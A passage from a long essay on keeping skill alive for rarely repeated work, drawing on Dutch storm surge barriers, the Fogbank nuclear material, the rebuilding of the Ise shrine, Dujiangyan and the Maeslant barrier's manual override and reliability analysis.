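Today's outsider shares a language and much of an education with the people who wrote the record, so passing the test is only weak evidence that someone could follow the record in 200 years. Repeating the test with younger engineers at every revision would show where the record is becoming hard to follow, while there are still people who can explain it. Even an engineer who passes would need practice before closing the gate in a real storm.

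## Passing on engineering skill when the work comes once in thirty years

Someone can learn to close a gate by hand by practising, but redesigning its control system is much harder to practise because the job comes up so rarely. The override must still work after every redesign. Engineers who replace the controls without understanding how the old parts worked together may remove a manual mode that somebody will need, or leave a switch that no longer does anything.

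The Dutch public works agency, Rijkswaterstaat, has worried about losing this kind of knowledge for more than forty years. It manages six storm surge barriers, most of them one-off designs. Kamps and colleagues interviewed ten people who work or used to work on the barriers, including every engineer they could still find from the design and construction years. They tested their findings in 16 further meetings over six months and read policy papers going back to 1983, when the agency was already counting how many specialists it had left in each discipline.

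### Seven-year jobs and thirty-year machines

A barrier's control hardware and software last 10 to 15 years, and its mechanical and hydraulic systems last 25 to 35. An engineer stays at a barrier for about seven years, so whoever plans the replacement of a hydraulic system has probably never worked with the person who designed it or with that person's successor.

Suppose one engineer at a time looks after a system, stays for seven years, and passes on 80% (an invented figure) of what they know about its design. After thirty years and four handovers, 41% of the original knowledge remains (0.8^4). If a control system needs replacing after 10 to 15 years, only one or two handovers happen before then, so 80% or 64% remains.

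Keeping engineers in the job longer would help. If each stayed for 14 years and passed on 80% of their skill, there would be only two handovers in thirty years, and 64% of the original skill would remain. With seven-year jobs there would be four handovers, and each engineer would have to pass on 89% to preserve as much.

The true loss may be smaller than in the illustration, because real teams overlap and some people stay for decades. It may also be larger, because the illustration assumes that nobody forgets anything while in the job.

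One of the people Kamps and colleagues interviewed said that staff were losing their knowledge of foundations and concrete because they used it least. Industrial automation caused the most trouble, so staff had to keep working on it and had lost less of that knowledge. If this is typical, people first forget how the most reliable parts of a system work.

### Four sources of knowledge and what is wrong with each

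An agency that needs expert knowledge for a redesign can look it up, hire people who have it, train people in it or work it out again. All four work to some extent, but Kamps and colleagues found an obstacle to each. Their summary, "cannot store, cannot buy, cannot teach and cannot make", is a little too strong.

Storing knowledge is difficult because nobody knows what a later redesign will require. Engineers discovered the unexplained assumptions in the Maeslant barrier's design when they had to reassess it for sea-level rise, a need its designers had not foreseen. The agency now has similar trouble with cybersecurity, which was not a priority when the barrier's builders filed their documents in 1997. Such gaps can stay hidden until the next redesign, when the people who could have filled them may have retired.

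Buying the knowledge works for common parts, but only one or a few companies understand some of the unusual ones, such as the Maeslant barrier's giant ball joints or the inflatable rubber dam at Ramspol. Even ordinary parts work together in a way that is unique to each barrier. A retired engineer explained that the speed and order in which the Maeslant barrier's pumps, valves and motors run affect the forces on its structure and foundations. A software firm cannot safely change that sequence unless someone on the project understands the structure.

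Outsourcing has made engineering skill harder to pass on. Rijkswaterstaat began handing more of its engineering to private firms in the 1990s, and in 2004 it adopted the principle of "market unless", which made outsourcing the default. The firms' engineers learn from each redesign and then leave. In 2015 a team from several organisations worked out how to deal with pits that the current had scoured near the Eastern Scheldt barrier. The team then broke up, and nobody made further use of what it had learned.

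The agency also needs some expertise just to be a competent customer. One interviewee described a colleague who spotted a supplier's mistakes because he knew how the system behaved. Several others wanted the agency to be able to do every task itself and to hire contractors only when it needed more people.

Most of the engineers who completed the first apprenticeships left for management posts or other employers. Later apprentices improved but did not reach the level of the original designers, and the retired engineers who had served as mentors thought they had forgotten a lot after years without using it. The apprentices had seen little of what they learned put to use during their training.

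The last option is to recreate the knowledge by trial and error, but a barrier that has to be ready for every storm is a bad place to experiment. Kamps, van den Bogaard and colleagues, in *Knowledge Continuity Aspects in Designs and Contracts of Dutch Storm Surge Barriers*, describe the attempts to replace the Maeslant barrier's control system. About three quarters of the program deals with the "unhappy flow", closures in which one or more components have failed. The agency wants proof that any new system is at least as reliable as the old one, without extra live tests that would disrupt shipping. It halted the first two attempts.

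Everyone interviewed agreed that the agency's current engineering advisers know less than the retired designers did. But some of the interviewees were those designers, and Kamps and colleagues did not test anyone's skill.

No closure has failed since the first barrier opened in 1958, and mixed teams have completed several difficult projects to their client's satisfaction. But a shortage of qualified engineers has contributed to several maintenance delays. Kamps and colleagues conclude that the agency needs its own experts mainly to prepare projects well and avoid mistakes and delays, since outside specialists can help with the hardest problems.

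But that record may make the current arrangements look better than they are, because the original designers were available for much of the time. Rijkswaterstaat rehired the Maeslant barrier's experts when the first technical problems appeared. Those experts are now retiring, and the agency is only beginning to find out whether it can manage without them.

### Forgetting how to make part of a nuclear weapon

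In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the United States' nuclear weapons, began a programme to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. The work required Fogbank, a secret material last made in quantity years earlier, but the plant that had made it, its staff and most of its records were gone.

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, explains what went wrong. NNSA had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost all the staff with production expertise had retired or left. NNSA had also dismantled the production facilities, except for a small pilot plant.

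NNSA recognised the danger at the outset and planned three precautions:

- build a new plant early enough to allow two years of trial production;
- practise in the pilot plant in the meantime;
- develop a substitute that was easier to make.

The new plant started about a year late, which halved the time for trials. Work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003 when the money went to other weapons. It resumed the next year, but NNSA did less than planned. Managers set the substitute aside, partly because they were confident they could make Fogbank again. In its own review of an earlier warhead programme, NNSA had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

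In March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty. The first refurbished warhead was finished a year late, in September 2008, and the problems cost $69 million. Of this, $24 million was spent keeping the assembly plant on standby, including keeping its technicians in practice.

NNSA denied having forgotten anything. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it attributed the difficulty to building a new production line from scratch, but conceded that losing experienced staff had made this harder. A 2009 Los Alamos journal article, quoted in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, is closer to the auditors' account. It reported that most of the original staff were no longer available and that NNSA had reconstructed the process from historical records.

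Nobody can tell how much of the delay came from lost knowledge, because the plant and the people disappeared at around the same time. An unrealistic building schedule and disputes over safety rules also held up the new plant. NNSA eventually recovered the process, and by its own account the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

Better records might have helped. Workers at Rocky Flats, a now-closed plant that made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, documented every process in detail. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that its staff still rely on those documents. This is a favourable case, though, because the laboratory still employs weapons specialists who can understand them.

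MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that people could partly forget how to design a nuclear weapon. If design stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, no experienced designers would remain to teach new ones. Later engineers could still build a bomb, but they would have to reinvent much of it because they could not learn enough from drawings and surviving weapons.

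Their evidence, in the version that MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, includes interviews with nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories. They also point out that the physicists who built the first atomic bomb badly underestimated the work. The basic idea was clear when the Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943, and the first plan provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. The Soviet and British programmes both started by trying to reproduce an American design and ended up reinventing a good deal.

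MacKenzie and Spinardi give three reasons not to exaggerate the loss. Later builders would know that a bomb was possible and roughly how hard it was to make. They could borrow skills from nuclear power and from conventional weapons. They might also find a simpler design that was crude but worked.

Fogbank fits this argument fairly well, although it involved making a single material and the gap was much shorter than two generations. The knowledge could be recovered, but doing so caused a year's delay and cost a lot of money.

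### Surgeons who do not get to practise

Knowledge can also fade in a profession that never stops working. In a 2018 article cited by Kamps and colleagues, Walker found that the British armed forces' surgical care for wounded soldiers improved over the course of each war. In peacetime, when gunshot and shrapnel wounds were rare, the medical services' staffing and capability tended to decline, a pattern now known as the "Walker dip".

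Sweden has responded by sending army surgeons to train in South Africa, where gunshot wounds are more common. The nuclear industry similarly lets engineers join reactor projects in other countries. This approach requires the same kind of work to be available elsewhere, and engineers at the Maeslant barrier have no second one to practise on.

Trainees can also miss out on learning when there is plenty of work. In conventional surgery, they can help early on with low-risk jobs such as stitching. Beane's 2019 study of robotic surgery, which Kamps and colleagues also discuss, found that the robot had removed these easy jobs, so trainees could not start contributing as quickly and learned less.

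The number of operations a hospital performs is therefore a poor guide to how many capable surgeons it will have later. The same may be true of other automated systems if the machine takes over the simple tasks beginners used to learn on and leaves people only the tasks that are too risky for beginners.

### Designs that leave less to pass on

Some barriers need less inherited knowledge because they can tolerate a failure. The Eastern Scheldt barrier has 62 gates and the Haringvliet sluices have 17 openings, so one failure does not let in enough water to cause a flood. The Hollandse IJssel barrier has two gates, one behind the other, and either can close the river alone.

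According to Kamps and colleagues, spare gates like these make the controls much simpler. If one gate sticks, the others still close, and the program does not need a separate plan for every combination of failures. Engineers can try out a change on one gate before applying it to the rest. Maintaining many nearly identical gates also gives staff repeated practice. The Hollandse IJssel barrier is the oldest of the six, yet its staff report few problems retaining knowledge.

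The Maeslant barrier has two gates, and both must close. Its designers could not copy the older barriers, because ships needed a channel with no obstacles and no limit on height. Rows of flap gates would have met that requirement with simpler controls, but they would have silted up and needed underwater maintenance.

The contract did not encourage the builders to think about later engineers either. It required them to maintain the barrier for only five years. Rijkswaterstaat, which had decades of experience with older barriers, was not supposed to interfere in the design.

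### Letting knowledge fall and rebuilding it

Rijkswaterstaat's current policy, from 2018, treats engineering knowledge as safe if at least two reliable partner organisations have it. Otherwise, at least two of the agency's own engineers must have it. The policy doesn't cover what those engineers should do with their knowledge in the decades when it isn't needed.

*Leveraging Research for Knowledge Continuity* (Kamps, van den Boomen and colleagues, 2026) proposes accepting that knowledge of rare tasks will decline, and restoring it shortly before the next redesign. Some traditions keep a skill alive by repeating the whole job on a schedule, but rebuilding a storm surge barrier for practice is impractical. Instead, students and doctoral researchers would take research posts lasting between six months and four years. They would work on a real problem at a barrier, read documents that may have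 been untouched for a decade, and question the remaining experts. Ideally, they would then stay to work on the redesign.

In the paper's simple model, work on the barrier adds knowledge, and 20% of existing knowledge disappears each year, which roughly matches an average career of five years at the agency. The printed formula carries forward the previous period's demand for knowledge, probably by mistake, since the text describes a supply that people gradually lose. If the 20% applies to the supply, ten years without relevant work would leave about 11% of the knowledge (0.8^10), and thirty years would leave almost none.

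The model also assumes that a redesign takes a quarter as long as the original design. Engineers then have less time to learn on the job, so the gap between what they know and what they need to know is wider than it was for the first designers. Research before the redesign is meant to narrow that gap. The curves are illustrative and are not based on measurements of anyone's knowledge.

The evidence that research posts can rebuild knowledge comes from 14 participants. Six managed or supervised research, and eight were researchers, from a bachelor's student to a postdoctoral employee. Kamps and colleagues conclude that the researchers had reached a high level in their own specialisms, comparable to that of the agency's engineers and sometimes higher.

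This evidence is weak because it comes from the researchers' ratings of themselves and their supervisors' ratings of them. The raters also interpreted the scale differently, as the paper acknowledges, and all of them were taking part in the programmes they were helping to assess.

Some of the by-products are more convincing. Researchers working on new control systems found errors in how the existing code handled combinations of failures that had never occurred. Another researcher discovered that information about a system was missing, early enough for the agency to deal with the problem before ordering the redesign.

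Keeping the researchers afterwards has proved difficult. All of them thought they would be most useful applying their results at the barriers, but the agency had few such jobs. Two managers separately described researchers who joined the staff and soon left because they spent most of their time on urgent problems unrelated to their research. Others were put off by the culture of meetings or the shortage of technical work. The paper does not give the proportion who stayed. These departures are a serious weakness in the plan, because a researcher who leaves takes away most of the tacit knowledge the post was meant to rebuild.

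More technical work inside the agency might persuade engineers to stay. Participants estimated that replacing control systems across all of Rijkswaterstaat's structures would take 15 to 20 years, enough to keep a permanent in-house group busy. Working across many barriers would also let engineers do a job more often than they could at one. If six barriers each needed new controls every 12 years, and the agency spaced the work evenly, it would replace one set every two years. An engineer who stayed for seven years would see three or four replacements.

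That experience carries over only if the systems resemble one another. They often do not, because different suppliers have written different software for similar purposes. The agency is now trying to make its systems more uniform.

### When nobody knows the date

People can rebuild knowledge in time only if they know when they will need it. Kamps and colleagues think this is a reasonable expectation for redesigns, because Rijkswaterstaat has detailed plans for all the upgrades and replacements it expects over the next thirty years.

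Their earlier study gives reasons for doubt. Nobody had planned for the sea-level reassessment that exposed the Maeslant barrier's missing assumptions, or for the cybersecurity review. New environmental rules made the hydraulic oil in the Eastern Scheldt barrier's main cylinders unusable, so engineers had to modify the system.

Emergencies are harder still to plan for. Suppose that research and redesign keep expert knowledge at an adequate level for ten years out of every thirty. An emergency equally likely at any time would then have a one in three chance of falling in those ten years. Experts would more likely be available for faults caused by worn-out parts or newly installed software, since these tend to occur around the time of a redesign, but a cyberattack or a supplier's bankruptcy could happen at any point.

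Research is also slow. A doctorate can take four years, and participants complained that even planned research often produced results after the agency needed them. Advance notice does not guarantee success either. NNSA had seven years and a sensible plan to relearn how to make Fogbank, and it still finished late.

Kamps and colleagues propose letting some knowledge lapse, mainly design knowledge, which people need less often than operating knowledge. The barriers' operating teams already train regularly, and Kamps and colleagues want the agency to keep assessing which knowledge is at risk.

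In an emergency, though, operators may also need design knowledge. Training can prepare them for failures that somebody has foreseen, but when a barrier has behaved in ways its staff could not explain, they have turned to the original designers.

An agency could use research posts to prepare for redesigns and still keep a permanent minimum of expertise for emergencies. This would include enough people to operate the system by hand, and at least two who understand the whole system, in case one resigns. How much more expertise the agency needs depends on how long the system can safely stand idle. The owners of a factory that can shut down for a year have time to find old records and train new people, but a flood barrier that has to close tonight must be operated by the staff already there.

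## Keeping skill alive by repeating the work on a schedule

People have repeated some jobs on a schedule for centuries, although a storm surge barrier would be too large to rebuild for practice. They repeat the work while some of the people who did it last time can still teach it, whether or not the object needs renewing. Newcomers start by helping and later direct the work, which lets them pick up tacit knowledge.

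### Rebuilding a shrine every twenty years

Ise, in central Japan, is the country's most revered Shinto shrine. The Encyclopedia of Shinto entry *Shikinensengū* dates the first scheduled rebuilding to 690 at the Inner Shrine and 692 at the Outer Shrine, its two main sanctuaries. A tenth-century legal code required officials to renew the main buildings every twenty years, using only new materials. For each rebuilding, carpenters build on an empty plot beside the old buildings, priests transfer the deity, and workers take the old buildings down. Craftspeople also remake 1,576 garments, weapons, musical instruments and other treasures.

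The wooden posts stand directly in the soil, so they rot. In 1906 two men proposed to Emperor Meiji that the posts stand on stone, with concrete under the floor. Okada, Katsuyama and colleagues (2013), in *伊勢の式年遷宮を考える* ("Thinking about Ise's periodic rebuilding"), report that this would have made the buildings last fifty or sixty years. The emperor refused because he wanted to keep the ancient way of building. His decision also meant that builders could keep passing their skills to the next generation, since hardly anyone works long enough to take part in two rebuildings sixty years apart.

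With a twenty-year interval, a carpenter who starts at 20 can help with one rebuilding, do skilled work on the next at 40, and direct a third at 60. Generations of forestry workers overlap in a similar way. AP reported in 2025 that Soju Ikeda, who manages a society for preserving traditional tree-felling, had driven his grandfather to the felling ceremony for an earlier rebuilding forty years before, when he was 24.

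Teaching may not be the original reason for the twenty years, and no early document gives the reason. Other theories are that the interval was based on how long stored rice keeps or on the average length of an emperor's reign. In *討論*, the discussion printed with Okada's talk, an Ise priest named Yoshikawa doubts that apprentices, experienced workers and masters could have worked together in ancient times, when average life expectancy was 20 to 30. This objection is weak, because averages that low are mainly due to child deaths, and people who reached adulthood could live much longer. Yoshikawa still thinks the teaching explanation is worth keeping for its value today.

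The 63rd rebuilding began in 2025 and will end in 2033, at a cost of about $390 million. Ten carpenters' studios work at Ise permanently, and others join them for the rebuilding. The reeds for the roofs take about eight years to grow. The shrine has planted cypress in its own forests since 1923, and those forests now supply about a quarter of the timber, according to Ross, in *Japan Kicks Off Sacred Ise Shrine Rebuild Using 13,000 Cypress Trees*. In 2013 they supplied about a fifth.

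The methods have changed more than the shrine's reputation suggests. In the 1268 rebuilding, according to one record, carpenters raised the frame less than two weeks after workers went to fetch the main pillars from the forest. Today the logs season for four or five years first, and carpenters use types of saw and plane that did not exist then.

### What came back after more than a century

The rebuildings stopped after 1434 at the Outer Shrine and after 1462 at the Inner Shrine. The national rice tax that paid for them had ended in 1431. The Ōnin War, which began in 1467, then burned much of Kyoto and scattered the carpenters and craftspeople the court used to send. Ise City Library's *三英傑と遷宮* ("Three great warlords and the rebuilding") recounts that the Outer Shrine was not rebuilt until 1563, and that both shrines were rebuilt in 1585 with money from the warlords Oda Nobunaga and Toyotomi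 Hideyoshi.

The Inner Shrine had missed about five rebuildings, so nobody who worked on it in 1585 could have learned from someone who rebuilt it in 1462. But Horikawa (2021), in *仮殿遷宮の研究* ("A study of temporary-shrine transfers"), finds that priests continued to move the deity to a temporary building during the gap when a damaged main hall needed repairs. A priest named Fujinami Ujitsune had also written a detailed record of the 1462 rebuilding, and some people in 1585 would have remembered the Outer Shrine's rebuilding 22 years earlier. The carpenters probably drew on the repair work, the record and these memories, though it is hard to say how much each contributed.

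The treasures are better evidence that repeated copying can fail to preserve a pattern. Before each rebuilding, officials went to Ise to draw the sets made twenty and forty years earlier, and craftspeople in the capital copied them. Inspectors rejected anything that did not meet the specification. Yet some ceremonial swords from the fourteenth to sixteenth centuries have curved blades instead of the straight blades of the older pattern. Okada and colleagues conclude that people did not always follow the pattern strictly, at least while the system was in decline.

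Copying from recent copies allows this kind of drift, because a mistake that inspectors miss becomes part of the next model. In 1920 a committee began comparing the treasures with older surviving objects and texts, and craftspeople used its findings to restore earlier forms. The set made for 1929 is reputedly the finest. Repetition kept people making swords, but they needed records and old examples to learn what the swords should look like.

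The makers of the treasures also have less other work than they used to. In ancient times they finished a set in about three months, which suggests that the skills were in everyday use. Now a set takes eight years or more, and hardly anyone else orders such objects, so the makers depend on a job that comes every twenty years and provides little income. After the Second World War, the makers of one type of woven box disappeared.

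### A riverbed marked with the right depth

Dujiangyan, on the Min River in Sichuan, diverts water to farms without a dam across the river. The governor Li Bing had it built in the third century BCE. The World of Chinese's *How the 2,000-year-old Dujiangyan irrigation system solved flooding in Sichuan* dates its completion to 251 BCE, while *Li Bing built the Dujiangyan* gives 256 BCE. According to Science and Technology Daily's *Dujiangyan Irrigation System Nurtures Sichuan's Granary* (2026), the system supplies over seven billion cubic metres of water a year, and a new branch canal nearly 30 kilometres long opened in October 2025.

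A levee splits the river into an outer channel, which carries away floodwater and much of the silt, and an inner channel for irrigation. Silt still builds up in the inner channel, so crews clear it in the dry season, between winter and spring. They have to dig to the right depth. According to the Asian Development Bank (ADB), digging too deep causes flooding, while digging too little leaves the farms short of water.

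According to tradition, Li Bing buried a stone horse in the riverbed to mark the proper depth. Iron rods replaced it in the Ming dynasty (1368–1644). SHINE, a Shanghai news site, reports that four rods still lie under the riverbed, one each from the Ming dynasty, the Qing dynasty, 1927 and 1994. The crew must keep digging until it can see the marker.

According to Google Arts & Culture's *China's 2000-year-old irrigation system that's still in use today*, the yearly repairs follow a six-character rule to dig the bed deep and keep the weir low. The weir is a spillway between the two channels. Raising it would catch more water, but less floodwater and gravel could then escape.

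An instruction to dig "deep" is too vague on its own, so the rod marks the exact depth. A new crew can find it without having met the previous crew or read a manual, because the rod is where they are working. They also learn fairly soon, from the next season's water, whether they dug correctly. Engineers could do something similar for an override by marking a hand-operated valve with the position it should reach.

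A marker doesn't show why a depth is correct, however, or when it stops being correct. Engineers have added reservoirs and diversion works to the system since the 1970s. If such changes altered the flow or the amount of silt, a crew that knew only to dig down to the iron might keep digging to the wrong depth.

### Relearning to navigate by the stars

The US Navy let celestial navigation lapse and then revived it as a fallback. Navigators using this method work out a ship's position by measuring the angles of the sun, moon and stars above the horizon. The US Naval Academy had dropped the subject by 2006 because satellite navigation was easier and far more accurate. It began teaching the basics again in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could jam or hack the satellite system.

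The revival was much easier than Ise's. After about a decade, many officers who had learned the method were still serving. Merchant navy officers had never stopped learning it, because international training rules require it, and the yearly almanacs of star positions were still in print.

But a course alone does not keep a fallback ready. Officers who learn to use a sextant at the academy and then rely on satellites for ten years may be little better prepared than those who never took the course.

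### How fast unused skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on how trained skills change when people don't use them. It found almost no loss immediately after training, but a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without use. If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average person did worse after more than a year without practice than about 92% of people did just after training.

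People lost more skill at cognitive tasks than at physical ones, and more at tasks that required accuracy than at tasks that required speed. This is a problem for overrides, because an operator may still turn the wheels and valves quickly but have forgotten the right order, or be unable to tell whether the automation has really failed.

These averages hide large differences between tasks and are of little use for very long gaps. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a newer review, covers 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. It notes that earlier reviews relied on a modest number of studies, most of which tested people after short intervals. Those earlier reviews are therefore not a sound basis for predicting what a carpenter remembers after twenty years.

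### Choosing the interval

The interval between repetitions of a job should be shorter than both the time that two working generations overlap and the time it takes for skill to fall below a usable level.

Suppose people work for 40 years, and each generation starts 20 years after the one before. Neighbouring generations then overlap for 20 years. If the job is repeated more often than every 20 years, at least one repetition must happen during the overlap. Ise's 20-year interval is right at the limit, which leaves little room for delay. If one rebuilding is missed, the youngest workers from the last one will be about 60 at the next, or about 80 if two are missed.

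Most workplaces have much shorter overlaps. If operators stay for seven years and each successor starts two years before the predecessor leaves, the operators have to repeat the job at least every two years.

The skill limit is often stricter. In an invented example, a crew that may have to run an automated pumping station by hand gets 95% of the steps right just after practice, then loses two percentage points a month. The crew needs at least 80% to run the station safely. It falls below that level after seven and a half months, so a two-year interval would be far too long.

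Practising every six months would leave the crew at 83% just before each session, but if it missed a session, it would be down to 71% by the next one. If it practised every three months, it could miss a session and still be at 83% before the next. Managers of a real station could find their own figures by testing the crew before each session, when its skill is lowest, since a test at the end would mostly show how well the session had gone.

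The carpenters at Ise can go twenty years between rebuildings because they have time to relearn the work. Some of them work at the shrine permanently, and the preparations for each rebuilding take years. An operator who has to take over in an emergency has no time to relearn, so pilots and reactor operators must meet minimum practice requirements every few months.

The overlap limit has exceptions too. The Izumo shrine, in western Japan, has a major renewal only about every sixty years. In *二つの御遷宮から考える* ("Thoughts from two shrine renewals"), Kimura (2015) stresses that Izumo's renewal follows a completely different idea from Ise's. Izumo can probably wait that long because carpenters and roofers do similar work on other shrines in the meantime, so the limit matters most for work that nobody does anywhere else.

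### What a schedule costs and what it leaves out

Ise's rebuilding costs almost $20 million a year, spread over twenty years. People support it for religious reasons, and few organisations would spend that much just to keep a skill. Even religious support has not always been enough. According to Okada and colleagues, three other shrines, Sumiyoshi, Kashima and Katori, once rebuilt every twenty years. In 812 the court restricted the work to their main halls because full rebuilding caused too many problems, and by the early thirteenth century all three had stopped for lack of money.

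Dujiangyan's dredging is more secure because farmers need the water every year. An organisation that wants a practice schedule to last should therefore look for useful work that exercises the same skill. For example, operators might run a pumping station by hand whenever engineers service its computer. If no such work exists, the organisation can save money by practising only the parts of the job that people cannot learn elsewhere.

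Another objection is that people can repeat a job faithfully without understanding it. In 1871 the Japanese government dismissed almost all of Ise's hereditary priests and appointed new ones. The rebuildings continued on schedule, but when the prince who headed the shrine asked the new priests about its older practices, they could not answer. In 1882 he founded a school to recover the old traditions, and it later became the university where Okada taught.

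Override practice should include questions about why each step is there, and operators should sometimes face situations where the usual step is wrong. The trade-off is that people who feel free to question every step may also decide they can do without the practice. Treating the old form as sacred helped Ise survive the sensible-sounding proposal of 1906.

The hardest problem with scheduled practice is that it tends to leave out the difficult cases. Crews at Dujiangyan dredge when the river is low, and Ise's carpenters know the date of the next transfer years ahead. Managers who want to practise running a service without its AI will be tempted to choose a quiet day.

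Adding one difficult case to each session does not solve this. If the pumping station can fail in twelve serious ways, and the crew practises one of them every three months, it will take three years to get through them all. By then the crew may have forgotten the first. A simulator would let the crew practise several failures in one session, but only those its designers had thought of.

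## Manual override of an automated flood barrier in Rotterdam

Engineers at the Maeslant barrier are losing design knowledge that they will need for the next rebuild. The barrier's crew also has the more immediate job of closing the gates if the automation fails during a storm. Analysts have tried to calculate how much difference the crew makes.

### How the barrier closes

The barrier stands on the New Waterway, the shipping canal between Rotterdam and the North Sea, and protects about two million people. Its two floating gates, each 210 metres wide, normally rest in docks on opposite banks.

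A computer system named BOS, from the Dutch for "decision and support system", decides when to close the barrier, without needing human approval. CGI, which built the system, says it recalculates the expected water levels every ten minutes. Rijkswaterstaat's *Maeslant Barrier* explains that the barrier closes automatically if the forecast exceeds 3.0 metres above datum (roughly mean sea level) at Rotterdam, or 2.9 metres at Dordrecht, further inland.

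1. BOS chooses the moment. Normally the gates close once the sea passes 2 metres. If the Rhine is very high, they close at slack water instead, which leaves more room behind the barrier for the river.
2. The docks fill with water and their doors open.
3. A motor unit on top of each gate pushes it out into the canal.
4. Valves let water into the gates, which sink onto a concrete sill.

This takes about two and a half hours on average. After the storm, pumps empty the gates, which float back to their docks. The system first did all this on its own in a real storm in November 2007, ten years after it went into service (Wijbrans, Buve and colleagues, *Software Engineering with Formal Methods*, 2008).

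Whenever flooding is expected, an operational team from Rijkswaterstaat watches the process and can intervene by hand. Walraven's slides for the agency, *Maeslant Barrier*, list training, exercises, tests and exams among the things that keep the barrier reliable. The team also has spare parts on site.

The crew's override depends partly on the software it is meant to override. *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025) describes how BOS sends general commands to a second system, BesW, which runs the pumps, valves and doors. Operators can send BesW commands from their own panel. They can also run individual devices from a local control centre, but only if BesW allows it. Rijkswaterstaat keeps the precise model of BesW confidential for reasons of national security, so outsiders can't check what the crew could still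 do if BesW failed.

### Why the designers took the decision away from people

CGI's explanation is that people make a wrong decision about once in 1,000 times, and that the ministry thought a computer would be safer. CGI sold the computer system, so it is not a neutral source. But *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance* (Mooyaart, 2025), a doctoral dissertation funded by Rijkswaterstaat, gives the same reason, citing the builders' 1989 design documents. The builders chose a fully automatic procedure to avoid failures from human error, because the barrier was allowed to fail only once in 1,000 closures.

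If people made the wrong decision once in 1,000 times, their errors alone would use up the barrier's entire allowance for failure, leaving none for faults in pumps or motors.

People may make errors more often than once in 1,000 times. *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact on the Maeslant barrier's Non-Closure* (Waasdorp, 2025) uses error rates from a handbook written for the American nuclear industry. By those rates, a highly trained operator fails to notice a simple signal about once in 1,000 times, but an untrained one gets a complex diagnosis wrong 60% of the time.

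BOS had to do far better, wrongly leaving the barrier open at most once in 100,000 times. CGI now says BOS is more than 99.995% reliable per operation. That means it fails less than once in 20,000 operations, which does not show that it meets the requirement. CGI also concedes that testing could not prove the required reliability, because it would take at least 2,000 years.

### From one failure in 1,000 to one in 100

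The non-closure probability is the chance that the barrier fails to close on command. According to the Port of Rotterdam's *Erratum Pilot Botlek Waterveiligheid* (2021), a value of 1/100 means the barrier stays open, on average, once in every 100 attempts to close it, for example because of a technical fault.

Soon after the barrier opened in 1997, experts inside Rijkswaterstaat began to doubt that it met its target of 1/1,000. A new analysis in 2003 put the figure at about 1/10. Mooyaart gives two main reasons. First, the designers had made one estimate for all the software, whereas the new analysts made one for each software task. The lowest value they could give a single task was higher than the designers' estimate for all the software. Second, the designers had assumed a very well-run safety organisation, which Rijkswaterstaat had not set up.

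De Deugd (2006), in *Achterlandstudie Maeslantkering*, reported that the Maeslant barrier and its smaller neighbour, the Hartel barrier, did not meet their required reliability of 99.9%. In February 2006, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Regeling van werkzaamheden* (2006), a member of parliament asked whether the failure rate could return to 1 in 1,000 or would stay at 1 in 100.

The barrier's failure probability stayed at 1 in 100. Rijkswaterstaat concluded that it could not reach the original target, and that accepting 1 in 100 would mean raising only 6 to 12 kilometres of dike. Its *Systeemanalyse Rijn-Maasmonding* describes how the agency also considered closing the barrier earlier, at a forecast water level of 2.8 metres, to offset the higher risk of failure. The study's main report, *Achterlandstudie Maeslantkering* (2006), predicted that the barrier would achieve 1 in 100 or better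 in the coming storm season.

To get there from 1/10, Rijkswaterstaat made two main changes. It began planning maintenance according to risk, and it formalized the informal practice of letting staff repair faults during a closure.

Dutch law now limits the chance that the Maeslant barrier will fail to close each time it is needed, under a rule reproduced by Omgevingsweb. In 2025 the limit was 1 in 100. The barrier's managers still have trouble meeting it, and they have added a second way to control the system that fills and empties the gates.

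The limit may become stricter. In September 2025 the government tightened the standard for another barrier from 1/200 to 1/1,500, according to the Staatscourant (2025), the official gazette. Mooyaart calculates that about 25 centimetres of sea-level rise could make the economically best standard for the Maeslant barrier ten times stricter. That would be close to the target Rijkswaterstaat gave up in 2006.

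### How the crew's repairs enter the calculation

Analysts start with a fault tree, a diagram of how small failures combine into a large one. The top event is "the barrier does not close". The next level shows events that could cause this, such as a dock door that stays shut, and the level below shows their causes, such as a broken winch or a software error. The full tree has about 9,000 basic events and fills roughly 1,600 pages, according to Walraven.

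The analysts then use the tree to list every minimal combination of failures that would prevent the barrier from closing. They consider the crew only after making this list, by searching a database of planned human actions for a suitable repair for each combination. If there is one, they multiply the chance of the technical failure by the chance that the crew fails to fix it in time.

The table shows how this works, with invented numbers and only three possible failures.

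| Technical failure | Chance per closure | Chance that the crew can't fix it | Chance that the barrier stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock door software stops | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Winch breaks | 1% | 30% | 0.3% |
| Ship damages a gate | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Total | 3.1% | | 0.6% |

The software error is the most likely failure, but the winch adds more to the final risk because it is harder to repair. Anyone who looked only at the fault tree would probably spend money on the wrong part. Waasdorp criticises the real analysis for keeping repairs separate from the tree, which makes it hard to see which failures matter most.

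The method also treats each repair as a separate task. But on a bad night the same few people might have to repair two faults at once, and a storm that floods the access road would make every repair harder.

For 2005, Mooyaart found that the fault tree alone gave a 4/100 probability that the barrier would fail to close. If the crew's repairs reduced this to 1/100, they prevented three out of every four failures. The designers had automated the barrier to avoid depending on people, but it came to depend on them to meet a standard ten times looser than the original.

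Mooyaart asked a panel of experts to rank possible improvements to the 2005 barrier, and they ranked human intervention after software failures first. This suggests that the repairs were sensible and did not just improve the figures on paper. However, some of the experts had worked on the barrier and may have known that Rijkswaterstaat had since adopted this measure.

### What better training might be worth

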